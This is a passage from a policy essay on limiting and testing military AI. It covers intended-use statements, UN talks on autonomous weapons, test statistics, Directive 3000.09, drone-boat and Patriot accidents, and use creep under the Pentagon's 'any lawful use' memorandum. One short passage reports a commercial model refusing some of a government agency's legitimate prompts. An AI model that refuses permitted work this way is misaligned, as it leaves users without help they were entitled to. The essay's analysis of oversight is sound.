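| Stopping conditions | No further recommendations after three false alarms in an hour, or if radar and cameras disagree for ten seconds |

The target entry gives width instead of weight because radar and cameras together can estimate a drone's width, but its weight can't be measured in flight. The numbers also have to be consistent with one another. At 120 km/h a drone covers 2 km in 60 seconds, so in the worst permitted visibility the operator and the duty officer have at most a minute to confirm the object and approve the jamming. If the duty officer usually takes 90 seconds to answer, staff will soon start skipping the approval. The drafters would do better to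 lower the maximum target speed or let the operator decide alone.

To apply the statement, score each entry 1 if the situation meets it, 0 if it does not, and ½ if the wording leaves the matter open. The lowest score decides:

$$S=\min(c_1,c_2,\dots,c_{12})$$

One clear failure puts a situation outside the use, however well it satisfies the other eleven entries.

On a clear morning with a light wind, the radar picks up an object 2.5 km out, moving at 60 km/h. The software labels it a drone and recommends jamming. An operator sees a quadcopter on camera, the duty officer approves, and the quadcopter loses its link. Every entry scores 1. The software could still have been wrong, for instance by labelling a large gull as a drone, but testers could have measured how often it does that in these conditions, so the developer could hardly call the error unforeseeable.

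The next evening an identical quadcopter approaches in fog, with visibility down to 600 metres. The weather entry scores 0, so the situation is outside the approved use. The software still produces labels and recommendations, because the statement is a rule for the duty officer and is not built into the code. For the software to stop making recommendations when visibility is below 2 km, an engineer has to connect a visibility sensor and a tester has to check that the cutoff works. The duty officer may still defend the base on other grounds, such as a sentry's report, but anyone who jams the quadcopter on the software's advice in that fog is knowingly departing from its approved use.

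The statement does not settle the third case. On a fine afternoon, a courier drone with a permit from the civil aviation authority is carrying blood samples between two clinics when it strays 400 metres off its route and heads for the runway. Every measurable entry scores 1, but the drafters did not say whether "permission to fly" still holds for an aircraft that has left its route. Jamming the drone might drop it on a road, but leaving it alone might let in an attacker who has painted a drone to look like a courier's.

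A default rule, such as treating every open case as outside the use, would spare the duty officer from interpreting the text in under a minute, but it could let the disguised attacker through. An amendment under which permission lapses 200 metres off the filed route would instead put the case inside the use, and the base would then jam some harmless couriers in strong winds. Either choice has a drawback, but someone can make it with enough time to consult the aviation authority. The original five words would have given the duty officer no reason to treat the quadcopter in the fog or the courier any differently from the first drone.

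### What narrowness costs

The main objection to a statement like this is that armed forces buy AI to cope with what they cannot foresee, and every entry takes some of that ability away. Suppose ten conditions vary from hour to hour, and each holds 95% of the time, independently of the others. All ten hold together only

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

or 60% of the time. Bad conditions tend to cluster, since a storm brings wind, rain and poor visibility at once, so the true figure would probably be higher. But an opponent who learns the limits can choose to attack in the hours that they exclude.

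How much this matters depends on why a limit is there. If trials showed that the cameras fail in fog, the base is exposed in fog with or without the weather entry, but with the entry, the people responsible for protecting it know they have to find another defence. If nobody has tried the system in fog, the limit may rule out a use that would work. The remedy then is to run more trials and widen the statement, although a buyer in a war may not have time.

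An intended use can also be too broad. "Protect the base from the air" would cover the fog, the courier and a flock of gulls, and a tester would not know from it what to try first. Since the drafters cannot list everything the radar will encounter, they can allow a wide range of inputs but restrict the outputs. The system could watch in all weathers and raise an alarm for anything it cannot identify, but recommend jamming only inside the envelope. A mistake in fog would then usually mean only that someone has to look outside and check.

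That answer suits surveillance better than weapons or planning. If a weapon has to choose and strike targets by itself, its output is the harm, and it has no milder output to fall back on. A commander wants a planning aid to make unusual recommendations, so restricting it to familiar ones removes much of the reason to have it. For such systems the objection still applies, and the buyer has to decide how much unexpected behaviour to accept.

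### Weapons reviews and expected use

Lawyers who review a weapon need a stated use too. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Neither Singapore nor the United States has joined the Protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

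Reviewers judge a weapon in its normal or expected use. They don't have to consider every possible misuse, since a soldier can use almost any weapon unlawfully. A rifle's expected use is easy to describe, and the rifle stays the same after the review. With an AI system, the result of the review depends heavily on how the intended use is worded. A reviewer can assess whether it is lawful to jam drones of a certain size within 3 km of a control tower. But if a contract permits "any lawful use", the reviewer learns nothing, because any such use is lawful by definition.

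Expected use includes what people will actually do. If everyone knows that duty officers jam in fog, a reviewer should not rely on a ban in the intended-use statement. Under a related civilian rule in the EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, a person who changes a system's purpose can become its legal provider.

Updates cause more difficulty. Suppose a developer releases a new version every month and a review takes three months. By the time the lawyers sign, the base is using a version three releases newer than the one they examined. Reviewing only the important changes is hard, because retraining can slightly alter all of a model's internal numbers, and engineers cannot tell from the numbers whether its behaviour has changed in a way that matters. They have to repeat the tests. A system that keeps learning in service is even harder to review, because two identical copies may behave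 differently after a month at different bases. The counter-drone statement deals with this by ending the approval at any update. That gives the air force a reason to put off updates, including ones that fix faults.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed putting similar limits into an international instrument under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose 128 member states decide by consensus. According to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and should train operators. Liivoja noted in 2025 that some governments had also considered writing existing principles on military AI into whatever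 the group produced.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, was more detailed. It called for limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon could carry out by itself. It also called for the weapon to stay within a defined perimeter and for people to be able to deactivate it in time. The weapon was not to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. States were also to review any modification that significantly affected how the weapon identified, selected or engaged targets. Most of these provisions used "should".

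The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted a stricter entry for targets. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to allow such weapons to strike only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops becomes a military objective through its use and stops being one when the troops get off, possibly while the weapon is on its way. A tank's status is much less likely to change in that time. The ICRC also wanted a ban on weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers.

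The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after deleting several safeguards. According to 한겨레21, these included the cap on engagements, the rule against changing mission parameters without human approval, the review of modified systems, and a requirement that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it to be absolute. A representative of the University of Nottingham had proposed defining predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use". This definition largely meets Turkey's objection. It makes a weapon predictable only relative to a list of conditions, so a state that wanted to show predictability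 would first have to write the list.

The group also deleted a ban on using weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on the information available, and that a weapon can be used lawfully even if its effects were not anticipated. The United States called the ban redundant. Austria said that it reflected existing law and that no delegation had previously objected. An attacker who has no idea what a weapon will do cannot make the reasonable assessment Israel describes, though Israel is right that war is unpredictable. Deleting the ban removed the clause that most directly tied attackers' duties to unexpected behaviour, though the duties themselves are unchanged if the ban restated existing law.

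At a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result", while Austria complained of fundamental last-minute changes, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, Turkey had said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, another United Nations transcript shows. Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), though it thought the talks had achieved more than the report reflected.

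The adopted definition may cover more than its drafters intended. It applies to weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the looser phrase could include sensors and software that merely might supply data to an autonomous weapon, and that states might then have to review them under Article 36. On that reading, the unarmed harbour drone could need a review if its tracking data could reach an autonomous missile launcher. One way to keep the drone outside the definition would be to forbid that connection in its intended use and block it in the network.

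The review conference of the full membership ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States extended the expert group's work through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which held that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Until at least 2028, each government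 will probably keep deciding for itself how tightly to define a weapon's use.

### Directives written in advance

During the talks, Pakistan distinguished human judgement, such as deciding whether a target is lawful, from human control, the ability to put that judgement into effect. Control in this sense can include setting the area, duration and target characteristics before a mission starts. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system before deploying it. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, borrows the idea from medicine, where patients write advance care directives about the treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

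The method is for systems that people cannot usefully supervise in real time. Some, such as cyber defences, act too fast, and swarms do too much at once. Others, such as an uncrewed submarine crossing empty ocean for weeks, act so slowly that people's attention drifts. Devitt wants commanders to train with these systems in simulations that run at a human pace, slowing down the cyber defence and speeding up the submarine, and to write the directive from what they learn. The method would also suit a submarine that is out of radio contact, though that is not the proposal's main concern.

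A statement of intended use covers every mission the system may undertake, while a directive covers one deployment and names the commander who authorised it. Investigators could compare what happened with what the commander had authorised, making it easier to show what the commander knew and chose, which matters for blame. Devitt does not specify which limits a directive should contain, and concedes that a directive may not fully explain a system's emergent behaviour.

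The medical comparison is weak in two places. A patient accepts risks to their own body, while most of the risk in a commander's directive falls on other people, who never agreed to it. And a doctor can ask the family what a patient's unclear wording meant, while a submarine has only the thresholds engineers programmed. "Stay out of foreign waters" therefore has to become a line on a chart with a safety margin. If the submarine's navigation can drift by 1 km a day underwater, a 5 km margin is gone after five days, so the directive must order it to surface for a satellite fix before then.

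## Testing and operating limits that keep a system within its use

The submarine's 5 km margin depends on the trials that estimated its drift at 1 km a day. Every other figure in an intended use also depends on tests, as does the claim that the system works within those limits. Singapore's Reliable principle does not specify a level of testing. To set one, a buyer must decide how often the system may fail, then work out how many trials are needed to show that it fails less often than that.

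### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose testers at the air base fly 300 small drones past the counter-drone system, one at a time, and it labels every one correctly. It may still fail sometimes. If it fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

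$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, testers who see no failures in 300 trials can put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. To support a claim of "under 1 in 10,000", they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The 95% describes the method, not any particular system. If forty systems that each fail 1% of the time took the 300-trial test, about two would pass with no failures.

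If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the testers would need about 475 trials in all before they could put the failure rate below 1%. They can't discard the failed trial once engineers have fixed the fault, because the repaired software is a different system and, strictly, its trial count starts at zero.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the base uses the system and what a failure does. If twenty objects a day cross the radar, a 1% error rate means 73 wrong labels a year. That may be tolerable while an operator checks each object on camera, but much less so if the jammer operates without that check. At 1 in 10,000, the base would expect less than one wrong label a year, but testing for that rate takes much longer. At ten minutes a trial, 300 trials take 50 hours, while 30,000 take nearly seven months of testing day and night. A simulator could run them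 all overnight, but the result would then apply only to simulated conditions, which include only the gulls, glare and radio noise that its builders thought of.

Test flights can easily fail to be independent. If testers fly 30 drones on each of ten afternoons, and any problem on a given afternoon, such as low sun in the cameras, affects all 30 flights, they have ten independent trials rather than 300. Ten trials without a failure only put the failure rate below about 26%.

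When a group of drones is tested, each patrol by the whole group is one trial. A patrol by six harbour drones counts once, however many boats they detect, because circling is a behaviour of the group. Testers also have to measure the group's behaviour. If they scored only how the drones labelled boats, they would record a patrol in which the drones circled as a trial with no failures.

### The same system outside its envelope

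Trials in clear weather support a claim about clear weather. Suppose the counter-drone system fails 1% of the time inside its operating envelope and 10% of the time outside it, and that a fifth of its operations take place outside. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.8\times 1\%+0.2\times 10\%=2.8\%$$

The overall failure rate of 2.8% is nearly three times the tested figure, although the tests were accurate. Of 28 failures in 1,000 operations, 20 would happen outside the envelope. The 10% failure rate outside the envelope is the least certain number in the calculation, because testers spend most of their time inside it. If the true figure were 40%, the overall rate would be 8.8%.

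The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in defence and intelligence, distinguishes reliability from robustness. It defines reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The 1% figure measures reliability, and the gap between 1% and 10% is a lack of robustness. A supplier can therefore truthfully quote 1% to a customer who will mostly see 10%.

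Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, shows how much accuracy can depend on conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the software correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its score fell below 30% in bad conditions such as snow. These figures describe software that is now more than two years old, and comparable public figures for its replacements are hard to find. The 60% score also does not measure how often the software labels a farm lorry as a tank, which a commander would want to know because that mistake could get the people in the lorry killed.

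### Limits that act during operation

If a fifth of operations fall outside the envelope, engineers can try to make the system detect when it is outside and stop. There are several ways to do this, and each has a weakness.

The simplest operating limit is a boundary in space or time. Software compares a drone's position with a line on a stored map and its clock with a set deadline, and turns the drone round or disarms it when it reaches either. The first check depends on an accurate position, and an opponent who broadcasts false satellite signals can make the drone compute a position inside the line while it flies well beyond it.

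A correctly placed boundary can also contain objects the system was not meant to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm against a particular tank formation spotted by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, each could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres that may hold other vehicles, including civilian ones. After five minutes, the area would have been about 20 square kilometres. Because the area grows with the square of the elapsed time, a short time limit is often more effective than a tight geographic limit.

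Checking position and time doesn't help with the floating jetty that the harbour model confidently labels a ferry, so engineers add a detector of unfamiliar inputs. One kind measures how far the model's internal representation of a new picture lies from those of its training pictures. Another runs several separately trained models and flags the input when they disagree. Someone has to set a threshold for either kind. If 200 of 1,000 operations fall outside the envelope, a detector that stops 90% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the rest cancels 220 operations, 40 of them needlessly. The system carries out the other 780 with a failure rate of about 1.2%, instead of 2.8% without the detector. Operators who see many needless stops tend to look for a way to turn the detector off.

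Such a detector cannot help when the input is wrong but looks ordinary. For example, an out-of-date chart has the same format as a current one, and a building that has changed hands since someone wrote its target file looks like any other building.

When a system reaches a limit, it needs a fallback, such as hovering, returning to base, stopping its recommendations or handing over to a person. The fallback must not depend on whatever has just failed. A drone that returns to base because its satellite navigation is unreliable, for example, needs another way to find its route. Fallbacks can also interfere with each other. If all six harbour drones lose their link at once and return to the same landing pad, they may collide over it. A handover to a person can fail if the operator has been watching an uneventful screen for hours and then has only four seconds to understand the situation.

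A human can order a system to stop only if there is a working link, enough time and some visible sign that something is wrong. Jamming removes the link, so designers have to choose in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. An opponent can defeat a weapon that stops by jamming it, but if the weapon continues, the operator cannot abort the attack in just the conditions where surprises are likely. Some armed forces appear to have chosen to continue. Russia's V2U drone, as Just Security describes it, can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. At least in the United States, the developer is also unlikely to be able to step in, because the White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on.

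Event logs record the inputs, the software version, the output and the operator's actions, with times. They don't stop anything while the system is running, but they let engineers reproduce a failure and count how often operations stray outside the envelope. The 20% in the calculation above is this frequency, and without logs it is a guess. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), guidance for American security agencies, accordingly treats monitoring and sustainment as part of fielding a system. Logs also serve later as evidence of who was to blame.

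Logs fail mostly because they leave out data. Four cameras at 5 megabits a second produce about 108 gigabytes in a twelve-hour shift, so it is tempting to keep the labels and discard the images, but an engineer then can see the error and cannot reproduce it. A munition's log is usually destroyed with the munition unless the data is transmitted first.

### Two accidents with drone boats

Stopping is a common fallback and is usually safe on an empty sea. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing several autonomous boats together off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, Reuters reported. Saronic had built one of the two boats and its rival BlackSea Technologies the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off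 California* (2025) describes footage of a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed.

Weeks earlier, in a separate test, the captain of a support boat had ended up in the water. According to DroneXL's *US Navy Drone Boat Program Faces Crashes* (2025), that accident involved a BlackSea drone boat under tow. GMT8 Press' *The US unmanned naval vessel team capsized during training* (2025), a rather muddled summary of the Reuters report, mentions a sudden acceleration and a capsize. It attributes both accidents to software malfunctions and human error, including lost communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external software that steered them.

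The stall was a software fault. It is less clear why the second boat hit the first. Its sensors may have missed a stationary hull, or its software may have predicted that the other boat would keep moving; either would be a fault in the system or its specification. But if the people running the test could have stopped the second boat while their colleagues worked on the first, leaving it under way was a human error. Similarly, in the towing accident, software may explain an unexpected burst of power, but a person decided to tow a boat whose engine could still respond to commands.

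Both developers could have tested their own boats thoroughly without encountering the situation off California, which required two boats from different companies and a breakdown. Only the Navy could test that combination, and it was doing so. Discovering the problem through an accident in a trial is much less damaging than discovering it in a strait full of tankers, provided that someone adds the case to the next round of tests.

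### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on testing autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They aim to reduce "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

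The definition depends on intention. If an operator selects a radar and the weapon hits a bus, the engagement was plainly unintended. Suppose instead that an officer selects a building, believing it is a barracks, and the weapon hits it, but the building is now a clinic. The patients' deaths may still count under the definition, as collateral damage that the commander never intended, but testing the weapon would not have revealed the officer's mistake.

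The directive requires testers to examine a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers can look for such behaviour by running the whole system many times under varied conditions and searching the records for anything odd, since they cannot write a test for a behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

The directive also requires some operating limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before the system is fielded, senior officials must check that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

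The directive sets no failure rate. Under it, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for setting the thresholds. A single rate for every weapon would make little sense, since a jammer and a missile do very different damage. But an outsider who learns that a weapon complied with the directive can't tell whether it went through 300 trials or 30,000.

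The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't cover the harbour drone, and it probably doesn't cover most software that ranks targets for a person to approve. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would belong. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that avoid review in either way must still be tested.

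The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. By early December there had been no prominent report of a new version, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force, though the Pentagon may have revised it quietly. The order also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress.

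How closely programmes follow the existing rules is a separate question. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's independent test office in the first half of 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office had only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track programmes on its oversight list. Many of those programmes may not involve AI, but the fast track exists to bypass steps in which testers would otherwise look at a weapon.

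In another report, GAO had recommended that testers help plan purchases and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's thirteen recommendations. A GAO survey of AI projects, some of them weapons that recognise targets, followed in October. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials conceded such projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

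### Singapore's verification work

In March 2025, DSTA was still developing what GovInsider called "verification and validation frameworks" for autonomous systems. Verification checks whether engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the real task. If a harbour drone's specification never mentioned wooden fishing boats, a drone that misses them would pass verification but fail validation when tested in the harbour.

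The head of the armed forces' AI centre has also named safe, reliable and robust AI as one of the centre's main concerns, repeating three of the four national principles almost word for word. GovInsider's account gives no thresholds or numbers of trials. A finished framework could set out how to determine the amount of testing an intended use requires, which the Reliable principle does not do.

It would have to work for very different products. At a technology summit in March 2025, the defence ministry announced partnerships with companies on autonomous flight and on generative AI to support commanders' decisions. DSTA and DSO National Laboratories, the country's defence research organisation, also planned to train language models with the French company Mistral AI. A test flight has a fairly clear result, because the aircraft either stays in its corridor or leaves it. Testers of a model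 that advises a commander must first agree on what counts as a wrong answer before they can count failures and apply the rule of three.

### Which results survive an update

Mistral will presumably keep improving its models, and a country that adapts commercial technology has to decide what to do each time a supplier releases a better version. The air base faces the same decision when the developer of its counter-drone system offers a new model.

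Some of the old test results still hold when the model is replaced. The radar's range and the visibility at which the cameras fail don't depend on the model. Tests of the boundary check still hold if separate code enforces the boundary. Tests of the stop button also hold, unless the new model is so much slower that it delays everything around it. But the error rates for labels do not carry over, because the new model may have learned a different rule from the same pictures. The operators' knowledge of the old model's errors is no longer reliable either. If they knew that the old model mistook gulls for drones at dusk, they checked more carefully then, but the new model may make most of its errors at noon.

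If the base kept the images with its logs, they can provide some evidence of how an updated model compares with the old one. Suppose the developer runs both models on 10,000 recorded objects. The old model mislabels 50. The new one corrects 30 of those errors but makes 10 new ones, for a total of 30. Although the total has fallen, the 10 new errors need a closer look, since they might all involve one type of aircraft that the old model never mislabelled. Once engineers have adjusted a model to do well on these recordings, a good score on them no longer predicts much about how it will perform on new objects.

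Testers can replay recorded data to evaluate a model that only labels its inputs. But a drone boat that turns left where its predecessor turned right will see things that nobody recorded, and a language-model agent's first action changes what it reads next, so these systems need new trials, live or simulated.

Directive 3000.09 requires testing after any change, to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. Its strictest provision, a possible retest of the whole system, applies when an update alters which operating states the weapon can move between, such as from searching to attacking. A new model can leave the possible transitions unchanged but make one of them more often. The general duty to test would still apply, but a programme office in a hurry could easily treat the change as minor. The White House memorandum at least requires that no company be able to modify a system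 materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

The Pentagon aims to field new models within 30 days of release. At ten minutes a trial, completing 30,000 trials in that time would require seven sites working day and night. It would be easier to run the new model alongside the old one and record its recommendations without showing them to the operators, who would keep using the old model's labels. At twenty objects a day, the base would complete its 300 trials in about two weeks, but 30,000 would take about four years, by which time the developer would have replaced the model many times.

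## How uses widen once a system is in service

When an air base installs a new model, everyone knows that something has changed. But a system's use can also widen while its software stays the same, because conditions change or people find new tasks for it. Developers build general-purpose models for many tasks, so these models have no single use to begin with, and the Pentagon now wants contracts that leave their use open.

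### Patriot batteries among friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly jets and killed the three men aboard. Engineers had programmed the criteria by which the Patriot recognised a missile, rather than having it learn them from examples. But much of what official inquiries into the shootdowns found applies to any system that ends up in surroundings its designers did not have in mind.

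The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, said that the Patriot's role in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The batteries ran mostly automatically, and the army trained their crews to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up. But in 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

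One of those aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British board of inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

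They had followed their rules. US Central Command concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and attributed the mistake to a failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment. The British board agreed that the equipment was faulty. It had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit, and a reply would have prevented the launch. But the board also found several causes on the Patriot's side:

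- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.
- The crew's training had covered generic threats, with little on false alarms, and had taught them to engage early. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
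- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The people who planned the return routes had not taken the Patriots' positions into account either.

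The other jet belonged to the US Navy, and its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, The Register (2004) reported. The Defense Science Board's summary suggests that the software misclassified his jet as a ballistic missile. Fox News reported a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter and its pilot bombed a radar in response.

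The Defense Science Board blamed the encrypted IFF mode, poor links between air-defence systems, and an automatic way of operating that did not suit Iraq. Many training exercises had already revealed the IFF weakness, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. By the rule of three, testers would have needed some 60,000 sorties without a mistake to show that the rate was lower than that. Yet the rate alone says little about how far a crew should trust an alarm, which also depends on how many real missiles are in the air. Compare the nine missiles of 2003 with an imagined attack by 900, with the same number of friendly flights and the same two mistakes:

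$$\frac{2}{9+2}\approx 18\%\qquad\qquad\frac{2}{900+2}\approx 0.2\%$$

In the heavy attack, a crew that fires at every alarm is wrong about once in 450 times. In Iraq, nearly one target in five was friendly. The software was just as good in Iraq, but the habit of trusting it, which made sense under heavy attack, had become dangerous.

A statement of intended use could have caught part of this. An entry on communications would have put a battery without its own communications equipment outside the approved use, and an entry on air traffic would have made someone ask how the system behaves when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. But withdrawing the battery would have exposed the ground troops it protected, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. Making crews wait for headquarters to confirm an anti-radiation alarm could also kill them if the alarm was real. The Defense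 Science Board still recommended more operator control, and it expected future wars to combine missile attacks with crowded skies.

### Tasks that users add

Suppose the harbour drone has worked well for six months. A duty officer notices that its tracks show which boats loiter, and asks for a weekly list. Customs officers hear of the list and start searching the boats at the top. The drone still flies by day, in good weather, over the same harbour, but it now helps to decide whom the state searches. Testers measured how well it detects boats, but not how well it tells one blue fishing boat from another on different days. That hardly mattered for alerts, but confusing two boats could now lead customs officers to search the wrong crew repeatedly.

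No single step here looks like a decision to change the drone's use, and an officer who finds a new use for good equipment is usually praised. A language model makes such steps even easier, because a new task takes only a new prompt.

The Pentagon's AI strategy encourages new uses of AI systems. In a 9 January memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "experimentation with America's leading AI models" throughout the department. One of seven priority projects, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million soldiers and civilian staff access to such models. Another, Swarm Forge, looks for new ways of fighting with AI. Officials are to decide which systems keep their funding mainly by measuring how much people use each one and what it contributes to missions. This gives programme managers little reason to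 discourage new uses.

There is a good case for experimenting, because the people who do a job often know best where software could help, and a central office could not list every useful task in advance. But it is hard to notice when an experiment has become routine. By May 2026, according to Pentagon figures quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), more than 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. Most of this is probably office work. But reviewing 20 million prompts at one minute each would take about 330,000 hours, or more than 160 people working for a year. Reviewing a random 1% sample would take two people most of a year. If 200 of the 20 million prompts used the model for a dangerous new task, the sample would contain two of them on average, and would miss all 200 about one time in seven.

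A new task can also run into limits that the developer trained into the model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a mild case from 2025. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Users who get a refusal can at least tell that they have moved beyond the model's familiar uses, but often a model will attempt the new task and do it badly.

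### The January memorandum and "any lawful use"

Hegseth's memorandum also required the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. They were also to arrange with suppliers for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and to make this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

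The memorandum reasons that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that a model may not do what its makers and users want. The claim can be true in a war, when a late system may lead to more deaths than a flawed one. But it covers all military AI, and the balance of risks is surely different for a tool that schedules lorries than for one that picks targets.

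Other parts of the memorandum weaken the checks that could make up for open-ended contracts. It lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so on its face the board could waive its requirements, although the memorandum does not mention the directive. Officials must also bring existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, which may affect the department's own 2020 principle that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses". The memorandum does not repeal that principle, but leaves officials to reconcile the two.

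### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Its military terms were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret security clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

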